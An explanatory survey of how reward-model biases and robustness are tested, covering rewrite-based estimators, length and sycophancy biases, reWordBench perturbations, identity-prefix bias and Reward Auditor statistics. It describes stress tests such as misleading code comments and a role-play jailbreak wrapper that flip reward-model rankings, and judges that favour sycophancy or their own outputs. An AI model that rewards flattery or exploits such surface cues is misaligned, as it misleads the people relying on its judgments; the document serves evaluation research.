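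A single uncontrolled pair of responses establishes little about a reward model's biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers to the question of why leaves change colour. One is correct and plain. The other is long, has bold text and invents an "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scores the false answer higher, at −3.0312 against −3.0468. Because the answers differ in length, bold text, opening phrase and truth, the pair can't show which feature raised the score. The gap of 0.016 also amounts to only a 50.4% preference for the false answer.

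Shinoda and colleagues also split RewardBench by whether the better response is longer or shorter. FsfairX gets 95.1% of pairs right when it is longer and 77.9% when it is shorter. GRM, another reward model, gets 89.9% and 89.3%, so a difference in difficulty between the two groups probably doesn't explain all of FsfairX's gap. But longer responses also tend to have more formatting and content, so the split doesn't isolate the effect of length.

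Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models, including FsfairX, with controlled pairs and found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than a plain comparison of averages suggested. They conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. A later model designed to fix FsfairX's biases, including length, also improved less on length than the plain comparison implied.

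### How the rewriter's habits get into the scores

If a pair consists of an original response and a single rewrite of it, the two can differ in more than the intended attribute, because a language model also changes things that nobody asked it to change. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make those reviews start with a consonant, and it fixed the typos as well.

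In one example, a misspelled response that started with a vowel scored −7.6. A rewrite that no longer started with a vowel, but also fixed the spelling, scored −5.6. Comparing the two makes starting with a vowel appear to lower the score by 2.0 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the clean version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero.

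Reber and colleagues' method, Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators (RATE), always uses this second comparison. The rewriter adds the attribute if the original lacks it, or removes it if the original has it, and then reverses that change in a second rewrite. The tester compares the scores of the two rewrites and does not use the original's score.

A short derivation shows why this works. Suppose that the score is f(A) + g(u), where A is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it lacks it, and u stands for everything the rewriter may change unasked, such as spelling or layout. The original has some value g(u₀), and rewritten text has an average value ḡ. Starting from an original without the attribute, the expected differences are:

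one rewrite: f(1) + ḡ − f(0) − g(u₀)

two rewrites: f(1) + ḡ − f(0) − ḡ = f(1) − f(0)

Rewriting a response once leaves an error of ḡ − g(u₀) that more data does not shrink. Rewriting it twice removes the error if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unrequested changes in both directions and the effect of those changes on the score does not depend on the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove that these two conditions are sufficient but do not claim that they always hold. A rewriter that adds facts when lengthening a response and drops them when shortening it would break the first condition, and the measured effect of length would then include the effect of those facts on the score.

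In the vowel test, the estimates from averages and from single rewrites moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while RATE stayed close to zero. RATE also helps when the rewriter makes a bigger mistake. In one dialogue, the original response asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". GPT-4o, told to make the response positive, explained the service instead, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. A second rewrite, which made that explanation negative, scored 0.094. The estimated effect of positive sentiment is 0.031 if the first rewrite is compared with the original, but 0.014 if it is compared with the second rewrite.

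Rewriting does not work when the attribute makes no sense for the response. For example, when asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative, GPT-4o produced the phrase "annoyingly the same size". Testers therefore have to read a sample of the pairs. They should also report results separately for originals with and without the attribute, because Reber and colleagues found that the two effects can differ substantially. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost them about $60.

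Another remedy is to rewrite each original twice, once to add the attribute and once to remove it, so that both versions have been through the rewriter. Wang and colleagues define their pairs this way. But most originals already lacked the attribute, so to save money they usually kept the original as the version without it, which brings back the error of the single rewrite.

The error can be large enough to matter because reward models respond to the styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations, positive or negative, averaged about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. If a reward model gives the rewriter's style higher rewards, a one-sided test will show a bias towards almost anything the rewriter adds.

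The same problem affects a variant in *DynaCF*, a 2026 paper on shortcut learning in reward models. The method starts from a labelled preference pair, strips formatting, wordiness or tone from the better response only, and measures how much that response's lead over the worse one changes. The worse response's score cancels, which leaves the difference in score between the original and a single rewrite. The method also takes the absolute value of each change, so random noise adds up instead of averaging out. Its other measure, how often the reward model's choice flips, has the practical advantage of not requiring scores.

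### Using several rewriters and checking the pairs

Wang and colleagues used three rewriters from different companies: GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. If the same bias appears with all three, it is less likely to come from the habits of any one rewriter. For individual responses, the differences measured with any two rewriters correlated at only 0.51 to 0.53.

For one attribute, long multi-sentence bullets in answers about TikTok ideas, the bias strength was +6.37 with GPT-5-mini as the rewriter, and +0.27 and +0.99 with the other two. A tester who had used only GPT-5-mini would have reported a very large bias. Wang and colleagues required significant results from at least two of the three rewriters, and this attribute did not meet that requirement. Using several rewriters does not protect against a habit they all share, such as correcting typos, but rewriting both sides of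 the pair does.

They also checked the pairs with GPT-5-mini, which found the attribute in more than 90% of the rewritten responses for every attribute except the long bullets (77%). It then graded how minimal each edit was, and at least 95% of each rewriter's edits got 9 or 10 out of 10, though GPT-5-mini was grading its own work in a third of these cases. In a more convincing blind check, a language model had to guess what had changed in each pair without being told the attribute, and about 93% of its guesses essentially matched the intended one.

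### What "Flattery, Fluff, and Fog" found

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the method of rewriting responses twice to test five attributes: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o made 100 pairs for each attribute, and the researchers compared reward models with people on the same pairs. The prompts for length, structure and jargon came from real chatbot users. For sycophancy, the researchers generated prompts that express an opinion on questions such as whether modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research.

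Three people judged each pair. The researchers calculated how often a model chose the version with the attribute, which they call skew, and how often its choice differed from that of the majority of the three judges, which they call miscalibration. The four reward models were all trained on the same Skywork preference data, so they are not independent cases.

Across the five attributes, the models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. Their largest preference was for structure, which they chose 89.5% of the time. People chose it about as often, so disagreement was only about 15%. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For the jargon version, the rates were 47.5% for the models and 20.9% for people. A tester who looked only for win rates above 50% would have flagged structure and missed jargon, which the models chose more than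 twice as often as people did.

People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. But the models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, so similar average rates don't mean that models and people prefer the same responses.

Some of that disagreement may come from the human labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three people tossing coins would score 75% on average. The reported rates were 71.9% for length, 74.1% for sycophancy, 77.3% for jargon, 80.7% for structure and 85.7% for vagueness. People could also answer "tie", so the comparison with coin tosses is rough, but the majority label on a single length or sycophancy pair is weak evidence. The difference in how often models and people chose the longer version is more reliable,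 because it averages over 100 pairs.

Disagreement on vagueness exceeded 50%, but the reward models may have been responding to layout. In the published example, the specific answer is continuous prose and the vague one is a series of short points under headings, and the models choose structure nearly 90% of the time. The researchers also labelled the vagueness pairs themselves, because the questions needed expert knowledge, so the labellers knew the hypothesis.

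To look for a cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the training data. Where only one response had a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Where only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, a small imbalance compared with the models' later disagreement with people. On the test pairs, the attributes correlated at +0.36 on average with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's.

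### A bias that exists for one kind of prompt

Wang and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that leads RewardBench 2, for bias on seven format attributes. They used 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets and 64 synthetic requests for how-to guides to everyday tasks. The table gives bias strengths with 95% confidence intervals, pooled over the three rewriters.

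| Attribute | Broad prompts | How-to prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +0.39 ± 0.09 | +1.04 ± 0.17 |
| Lists | +0.02 ± 0.14 | +2.30 ± 0.28 |
| Italics | −0.60 ± 0.10 | −0.74 ± 0.17 |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 ± 0.10 | −0.64 ± 0.18 |
| Links | −0.84 ± 0.14 | −0.10 ± 0.18 |
| Affirmative opening, such as "Sure" | −0.48 ± 0.08 | −0.86 ± 0.16 |
| Emoji | −2.20 ± 0.16 | −1.48 ± 0.20 |

The model shows no preference for or against lists on broad prompts. On how-to prompts, adding a list raises the score by 2.30 on average, which corresponds to a 91% preference for the response with the list. Adding links clearly lowers the score on broad prompts but has almost no effect on how-to prompts.

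Opposite preferences can nearly cancel out in an average, as in Ghazaryan and Dönmez's stereotype results. If a tenth of the prompts had a bias strength of +2.30 and the rest had −0.23, the average would be +0.02. A tester should group prompts by kind before averaging and include the kinds on which the policy will train. A team building a cooking assistant, for example, would learn little from the broad column.

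The intervals may be somewhat too narrow because they treat three rewrites of one response as independent, which they are not. At a correlation of 0.5, the correct intervals would be about 1.4 times as wide. The result for lists would still clearly hold.

These measurements do not show that the preference for lists is a mistake. People following a recipe may well want numbered steps, and the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study preferred structure as much as the reward models did.

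### Who decides that a preference is an error

Human labels are the natural reference because a reward model stands in for human judgment, but they are slow to collect and often noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per judgment, so three judgments on each of 100 pairs cost $300 per attribute. People can also share the bias being tested. If they prefer flattery, their labels will agree with a reward model that favors it.

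Reusing existing votes takes less work than collecting new ones. *BiasReducer* (2026) selected 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always scored the shorter response higher would get all these pairs right, so a tester also needs pairs in which people preferred the longer response.

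Shinoda and colleagues found that correcting a reward model for length can make it less accurate on some pairs. They applied an existing length correction to FsfairX and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% when the better response had the plainer style, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% when it had the more elaborate style.

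A language-model judge can label thousands of pairs, although these calls were still the main expense for Wang and colleagues. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and argued that the choice of judge should matter little if the judge is capable and aligned with human values. That is plausible for blatant faults, but the judge may share the reward model's subtler biases, and the test will then miss them. The language-model judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose sycophantic responses about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a study of how such judges justify their verdicts, cites evidence that they penalise expressions of uncertainty while people do not. A test that used these judges as its reference would miss the same bias in a reward model.

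*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews research finding that judges also tend to favour a response because of its position or because they wrote it themselves. A tester can deal with position bias by showing each pair in both orders. Self-preference is a concern when the judge and the rewriter are the same model or come from the same company. In Wang and colleagues' full results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the rewrites by Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest win rate for 11 of 17 attributes. One of these attributes was describing the mistakes that get wrongdoers caught, which had a win rate of 0.57 with Haiku's rewrites and 0.23 and 0.21 with the others. Haiku may have made better edits, but a tester who used only Haiku would have concluded that the judge favoured the attribute.

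*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that overall accuracy can hide a judge's particular preferences, just as it hides a reward model's. The judge needs to agree with people on the attribute under test, and a tester can check this on a small sample of hand-labelled pairs.

Testing for a bias doesn't require a judge if one response in each pair is known to be wrong. Fein and colleagues used school maths problems with known answers. For each problem, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length (about 171 and 184 words on average), then expanded the correct one to about 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution equally often whether it is short or long. An older model based on DeBERTa preferred it more often when it was long. Several newer models preferred it less often when it was long, which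 suggests that attempts to remove the preference for length overcorrected.

To test for hedging, researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers. When only the correct answer had this opening, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. To test for sycophancy, they put a wrong answer into the user's message, using only questions that the reward model had got right without it. The models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B did so 31% of the time.

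These errors are hard to dispute, because the reward model scored a false answer above a true one. Constructed pairs can still have the rewriter problem, as in the maths test, where only the long solution had been rewritten. Their main limitation is that they require questions with checkable answers. No amount of warmth is provably wrong in a reply to someone whose presentation went badly, for example. For attributes like that, the tester still needs people, at least to label enough pairs to check a language-model judge.

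## Testing whether scores survive changes that should not matter

When applied to reward models, the CheckList method's invariance tests usually start from preference pairs whose better response is already known, so they need no judge. The tester changes the prompt or both responses in a way that should not affect the ranking, which is called a perturbation. If the reward model then scores the worse response higher, or gives the better one a much smaller lead, something other than quality is affecting its scores.

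Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, explain why both responses should get the same treatment. Putting quotation marks around a response keeps its meaning but makes its style worse, so a lower score would be fair. If both responses have the quotation marks, the penalty applies to both and the order should hold:

r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l) exactly when r(x̃, ỹ_w) > r(x̃, ỹ_l)

Here y_w is the better response, y_l is the worse one, and the tilde marks the changed versions.

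A bad reward model can still pass an invariance test. A model that always scored the longer response higher would pass every test whose changes left that response longer than the other, so invariance results are only informative alongside an accuracy figure.

### What reWordBench found

Wu and colleagues took the pairs in the original RewardBench and applied 28 perturbations, which fall into three families.

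| Family | Number | How the researchers made them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 9 | Fixed templates | Spaces on both sides of every punctuation mark |
| Naturalistic | 10 | Software that imitates noisy real input | Typos from neighbouring keys, such as "pcean" for "ocean" |
| Domain-targeted | 9 | Changes designed for code, maths or safety prompts | Comments after each line of a Python program |

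They tested ten models that were near the top of RewardBench in December 2024, seven scalar and three generative. The table shows some of the largest losses, with two milder perturbations for comparison.

| Perturbation | Reward model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "# bad" after each line of the right code, "# good" after each line of the wrong code | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 96% | 10% |
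| A role-play prompt about an amoral chatbot, wrapped around a harmful request | Self-taught-evaluator-70B | 91% | 8% |
| The wrong code pasted after the right code, and the reverse | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 86% | 13% |
| Prompt encoded by shifting each letter two places | GRM-Llama3-8B | 92% | 19% |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | GRM-Llama3-8B | 90% | 51% |
| Answer formats of the right and wrong maths solutions swapped | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 95% | 73% |
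| Prompt and responses paraphrased | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 91% | 75% |
| Ten quotation marks on each side | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 91% | 92% |

An accuracy of 10% means that the comments decided almost every pair. Eight of the ten models fell below 50% on this test. But when the researchers put "# bad" after every line of both programs, GRM-Llama3.2-3B's accuracy fell only to 90%. The large drop came mainly from the comments differing between the two responses, so this is closer to a bias test than to a strict invariance test. Sensitivity to the comments is still a fault, because comments have no effect on what a program does.

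The maths result shows how a benchmark can overstate a reward model's ability. In RewardBench, every right maths solution gives its final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one gives it under the heading "# Answer", so a reward model can score well by recognising the box. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the Skywork model lost more than 20 points, while internlm2-20b-reward lost none.

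Some of these losses matter more than others. A reward model that fails on an encoded prompt may be unable to decode it, and few users encode their prompts. The published example of the two-place shift also describes it as a shift of 13 places, which probably made decoding harder. Paraphrases are a more realistic test, and most of the models lost between 8 and 16 points on them. Adding a random Twitter handle caused a loss of at most 2 points.

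The perturbations also changed the models' ranking. Of the seven scalar models, the one most accurate on the original pairs was no longer first under 18 of the 28 perturbations. A team choosing between reward models by their benchmark rank could therefore choose a different one if some noise were added to the inputs.

Wu and colleagues found that raw scores often changed a lot even when the ranking stayed the same, and they warn that this could make reinforcement learning unstable. The concern is stronger for changes to the responses than for changes to the prompt, because changing the prompt can shift both responses' scores by the same amount, which is harmless.

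### Training on paraphrases as a repair

Wu and colleagues then tried to make a reward model more stable. They used a dataset in which each response has a human score s, had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase every response, and trained the reward model to minimise

average of (r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term pulls the score towards the human label. The second penalises any difference between the scores of a response y and its paraphrase ỹ, with a strength α that they set to 10. The table compares the resulting reward model with one trained on the same data without the second term.

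| RewardBench category | Standard: original pairs | Standard: perturbed pairs | With penalty: original pairs | With penalty: perturbed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The drop in accuracy from perturbation roughly halved in the two chat categories. It also shrank for perturbations that look nothing like paraphrases, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than tolerance of rewording. But the penalty lowered accuracy on the original pairs in every category. In the safety category, it lowered accuracy on the perturbed pairs too, so the smaller drop there only reflects a lower starting point.

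The researchers tested whether the repair helped a policy by using best-of-N selection, with 64 responses per prompt, and rejection sampling. Outputs chosen with the penalised model won up to 59% of comparisons against those chosen with the standard one. Llama-3-70B-Instruct both wrote the training paraphrases and judged these comparisons, so some of the advantage may come from the judge favouring wording similar to its own. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the win rates in three settings were 58%, 57% and 52%. Each setting had 100 to 250 comparisons, so the 52% rate is indistinguishable from chance.

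### A short prefix on one response

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether a stated identity changes a reward model's preferences. They put a short sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." at the start of each response and left the prompt unchanged. They used the prefixes only as a probe, noting that real preference data doesn't look like this.

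Two measurements, auto-influence and cross-influence, need only the reward model's choices. The auto-influence test compared two copies of the same response with different prefixes and recorded how often each copy won. The text is otherwise identical, so an unbiased model should choose each copy half the time. The cross-influence test put one prefix on the better response and another on the worse one, and measured how far accuracy moved from its value without prefixes.

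The main case was a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on answers from a Reddit legal advice forum, with upvotes as labels. It scored the "woman" copy higher than the "man" copy 90% of the time. For the race prefixes, it scored "I am black." higher than "I am white." 79% of the time.

A 90% win rate doesn't show how strong the preference is. The two texts in each comparison are identical except for the prefix, so even a tiny difference in score decides the result. Cross-influence gives a better idea of strength because it tests the prefix's effect against a real difference in quality. Without prefixes, this reward model was right on 79.1% of pairs.

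| Prefix on the better response | Prefix on the worse response | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | "I am a woman." | −17.96 |
| "I am a woman." | None | +8.95 |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | −9.16 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | +5.81 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a woman." | −0.10 |

Adding the same prefix to both responses had almost no effect, much like adding identical comments to both programs in reWordBench. Adding different prefixes changed accuracy by 6 to 9 points, so the reward model still ranked most pairs by quality. The largest effect came from adding a prefix to only one response. The model apparently favoured any statement of identity over none, and also favoured one gender over the other.

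The published averages mix these two preferences. For race, the average deviation from an even split was 0.366, but it was 0.282 for comparisons between two racial prefixes alone. Kumar and colleagues found deviations of a similar size in reward models built on seven different language models. They suggest that the bias comes from the preference data, which all seven shared. The language models may also have picked up some of the same associations before they were trained as reward models. Kumar and colleagues report that adding altered examples to the training data reduces the bias.

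### How Reward Auditor measures lost confidence

Counting flipped rankings misses pairs where the better response only just stays ahead. Zang and colleagues designed Reward Auditor to detect this smaller kind of damage, and to separate it from chance. For one reward model and one perturbation, the procedure is:

1. Score both responses in each preference pair and convert the gap into a confidence, M = sigmoid(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the scores of the better and worse response.
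2. Apply the perturbation, score the pair again, and compute the new confidence M′.
3. Subtract to get the loss for that pair, Δ = M − M′. A positive value means that the reward model has become less sure of the better response.
4. Divide the mean loss by the standard deviation of the losses. This is the effect size, a version of Cohen's d for paired data.
5. Compute the t statistic, which is the effect size multiplied by the square root of the number of pairs.
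6. Use a permutation test to find how often chance alone would produce a t statistic this large.

The permutation test relies on a simple idea. If the perturbation has no systematic effect, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and swapping them for any pair would be just as likely. Swapping them reverses the sign of Δ. The tester therefore gives each Δ a random sign, recomputes t, and repeats this B times. If c of the B random versions have a t statistic at least as large as the real one, then

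p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

Adding one to both c and B keeps p above zero when no random version reaches the real value. It also prevents a small excess of false alarms. With B = 100 and a threshold of 0.05, the plain fraction c/B would raise a false alarm in 6 out of 101 cases (5.9%), compared with 5 out of 101 (5.0%) after the correction.

Reward Auditor rejects a reward model as unsuitable for a perturbation only if the p-value is below the threshold and the effect size exceeds a margin the tester set in advance.

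### A miniature example

Suppose a tester replaces words with synonyms in six pairs. The scores are invented.

| Pair | Gap before | Gap after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.65 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 2.94 | 1.59 | 0.95 | 0.83 | +0.12 |
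| 6 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.62 | +0.08 |

Every gap stays positive, so accuracy is 100% before and after. The mean loss is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.085, which gives an effect size of 1.18 and a t statistic of 2.9.

Six losses have only 2⁶ = 64 possible sign patterns, so we can check them all. The real losses add up to 0.60. Only one other pattern, with all six signs positive, gives a total at least that large, so the exact p is 2/64, or 0.031. A tester who drew 999 random patterns would expect about 31 to reach the real total, giving p = 32/1000 = 0.032. With six pairs, the exact p cannot be smaller than 1/64, or 0.016, however bad the fault.

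The effect size is the mean loss of confidence divided by the standard deviation of the losses, so it does not measure how much confidence the model lost. If a reward model loses 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 on three pairs, the effect size is 2. If it loses 0.50 on one pair out of ten and nothing on the rest, the effect size is 0.32, although the mean loss is larger and one ranking has probably flipped. A tester should also report the mean loss and the number of flips.

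### Testing ten perturbations at once

Zang and colleagues test ten perturbations. Five change the prompt by adding quotation marks, spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link or typos. The other five rewrite the responses by substituting synonyms, making them longer, adding Markdown structure, translating them into another language, or both translating them and adding structure.

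If a tester ran ten independent tests on a reward model with no faults, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported faults. The tester sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/10, and reports faults for the first k tests.

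| Rank k | p-value | Threshold | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.030 | No |
| 7–10 | 0.21 and above | 0.035 to 0.050 | No |

The tester reports four faults. The synonym result from the miniature example (p = 0.032) would have been significant if it were the only test, but it is not significant here.

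Zang and colleagues use a modified version that accounts for the two groups of perturbations by dividing each threshold by the estimated probability that the perturbation is harmless. If that estimate were 0.5 for the response-side changes, their thresholds would double, and the synonym result would meet its threshold. The modified version detects more real faults when they cluster in one group, but its results depend on how well the tester estimates those probabilities.

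The permutation test matters most for small samples. Zang and colleagues show that the losses often don't follow a bell curve, and report correlations as low as −0.02 between p-values from an ordinary t-test and those from a rank-based test. But with more than a hundred pairs, a t-test and a permutation test that uses the same statistic should normally give similar answers. Such a low correlation may have another cause, such as comparing a two-sided test with a one-sided one.

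### Results for 26 reward models

Zang and colleagues applied the procedure to 26 reward models on RM-Bench. They write that 21 of the 26 failed under both prompt-side and response-side changes in the chat category, but their results table marks at least one significant loss for 22 models and significant losses in both groups for 15.

Translation was the most common problem, with significant losses for 22 models, followed by synonyms with 20. Maths and code were steadier than chat and safety:

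| RM-Bench category | Models with at least one significant loss |
|---|---|
| Chat | 22 of 26 |
| Safety, requests a model should answer | 21 of 26 |
| Safety, requests a model should refuse | 19 of 26 |
| Maths | 10 of 26 |
| Code | 8 of 26 |

The researchers conclude that reward models are more robust where answers are objectively right or wrong. But the figures for maths and code would also look good if the models scored those answers poorly, because a model that scores at random has no systematic confidence for the changes to reduce.

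Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, did badly on this audit. Its effect size for synonyms in the chat category was 0.449, the largest of all 26 models, and its effect size for translation was 0.549. A high benchmark rank evidently does not guarantee that scores stay stable under rewording. However, the change in this model's accuracy suggests a different conclusion.

| Perturbation | Effect size of lost confidence | Size of the change in accuracy |
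|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.549 | 0.8 points |
| Synonyms | 0.449 | 0.0 points |
| Typos in the prompt | 0.271 | 8.5 points |
| Web link after the prompt | 0.255 | 14.7 points |
| Username after the prompt | 0.188 | 12.4 points |
| Longer responses | −0.382 | 0.8 points |

The steps between the published accuracy figures imply that the chat category has 129 pairs. Synonyms therefore left the number of correct rankings unchanged, and translation changed it by one. A web link changed it by 19, although its effect size was about half as large. The web link therefore matters more to a team that uses the reward model for best-of-N selection, where only the order of responses matters. Zang and colleagues label these changes in accuracy as improvements, but the sign may be reversed, because they also list a 51-point improvement from quotation marks for another model.

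The negative effect size for longer responses means that the reward model's confidence rose. Reward Auditor does not count this as a fault, because its one-sided test detects only losses of confidence, but the rise still shows that the model's confidence depends on length. On the chat prompts of the original RewardBench, the same model's effect size for longer responses was +0.420, a significant loss. A tester who used only one of the two benchmarks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

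Testing with one group of perturbations also doesn't replace testing with the other. In chat, the correlation between a model's risk under prompt-side changes and its risk under response-side changes was only 0.47, compared with 0.90 for requests that a model should refuse.

### Whether the risk score predicts a trained policy

Zang and colleagues claim that their risk score predicts how well a reward model will train a policy. They used each of ten reward models, five with low risk and five with high risk, to train two copies of a Llama 3 8B policy with PPO. One copy trained on clean prompts, while the other trained on prompts with added noise and was instructed to make the stylistic changes from the audit in its responses. GPT-5 compared the two copies' answers on 100 prompts. The copy trained with noise won less often when the reward model's risk score was higher, with a rank correlation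 of −0.881.

The choice of reward models accounts for much of the −0.881 correlation. If all five high-risk models did worse than all five low-risk ones, but risk had no relation to performance within either group, the correlation would still average −0.76. To reach −0.881, the correlations within the two groups need to average only about −0.5, which is weak evidence with five models in each. Models from the middle of the range would have been a harder test.

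The comparison with accuracy has a similar problem, because Zang and colleagues picked the ten models for their extreme risk scores, not for extreme changes in accuracy, which gave the risk score an advantage. The change in a reward model's accuracy under perturbation had a correlation of only −0.261 with the same win rates, and they take this as evidence that their score is the better predictor.

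The policies also trained on chat prompts from RM-Bench, the benchmark that supplied the risk scores, with the same kinds of perturbation. The experiment supports only the claim that if a reward model loses confidence under certain changes, training with those changes present tends to produce a worse policy than training without them. The win rate compares each policy only with its own clean copy, so it does not show which reward model trains the best policy. The experiment also does not show what would happen with different prompts.

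### Whether the right ranking really stays the same

All of these results assume that the perturbation leaves the better response better. This assumption is easy to accept for quotation marks or a random username. It is riskier when the perturbation rewrites the responses, for the same reason that rewriters caused problems in the bias tests.

Lengthening a response can introduce an error, as one of Zang and colleagues' published examples shows. The question is which weekday the 23rd falls on if the first of the month is a Monday. The original response correctly gives Tuesday, but the longer version contains an arithmetic error and ends with Wednesday. If the original was the better response in its pair, a reward model should have less confidence in the longer version.

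The synonym example has the opposite problem. The original describes flæskesteg as a Danish "roast beef dish" made from pork belly, which contradicts itself. The rewritten version calls it roasted pork belly, which corrects the mistake. If this was the worse response, the correction removes part of the reason for preferring the other one, so confidence in that preference should fall. We can't tell from two examples how common such changes in content are, but they make it hard to attribute the large synonym effects purely to sensitivity to wording.

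In the published example of a translation test, the response changes from English to Chinese while the prompt stays in English. The more accurate of two Chinese answers is still better, so a flipped ranking would be a fault. A drop in confidence might not be, because a user who reads no Chinese can't use either answer, and a reasonable judge might then have only a slight preference. Translating the prompt as well would make for a cleaner test.

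Changes to the prompt can also change which response should rank higher. In one reWordBench example, the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The better response names two, and the worse one names three. Deleting a random word from the prompt could remove "two", and with it the reason for the ranking. Wu and colleagues limited this risk by requiring the changed text to stay close to the original on an automatic measure of similarity, but a single missing number may barely affect such a measure.

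A tester can check for these problems by showing a sample of the perturbed pairs to a reference judge without saying which response was originally better. For code, running both programs is enough. If the judge still picks the original winner in 92 of 100 synonym pairs and the reward model flips on 5, those 5 may all be among the 8 pairs where the judge no longer picks the original winner. The flips may therefore be correct, and the tester needs to look at those 5 pairs individually.

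## Scoring every one-word answer to compare values

Exhaustive token search starts from a single question, whereas the earlier tests start from a suspected attribute or a set of labelled pairs. Christian and colleagues give a reward model a value-laden question, score every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer, and examine the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2's about 256,000, so the search is large but finite, and it finds the exact best and worst one-token answers without sampling.

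The researchers tested ten open reward models on their main question, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Nine were from the top twenty of the original RewardBench, and the other was a smaller model with 2 billion parameters. Four were built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. The models' average scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6, so comparisons between models have to rank answers within each model.

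### Two models from one developer

The clearest contrast is between GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B, which come from the same developer. The Gemma model gives its highest scores to variants of "love", followed by words such as "wonder" and "hope". The Llama model scores "freedom" highest and also ranks "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

The two rankings differ even more at the bottom. The Gemma-based model gives its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model mostly to fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness influenced the first ranking and training for helpfulness influenced the second. But *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, their 2026 follow-up, states that the two models were trained on the same preference data, which makes that explanation less likely.

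Ranking words can exaggerate the differences between their scores. The Llama-based model scores "freedom" at 3.36, "LOVE" at 3.25 and "love" at 2.28. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, "freedom" has only a 53% chance of being preferred to "LOVE". Writing "love" in capitals adds 0.97 to its score, about nine times the gap between "freedom" and "LOVE". A tester should compare several spellings of each word before concluding that a reward model values one thing over another.

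Christian and colleagues also compared the models with people, using about 1.8 million choices made by 12,515 users of EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two items they rank higher. The researchers changed the question to ask for the greatest "thing, person, or concept" and had each model score the site's roughly 7,500 items.

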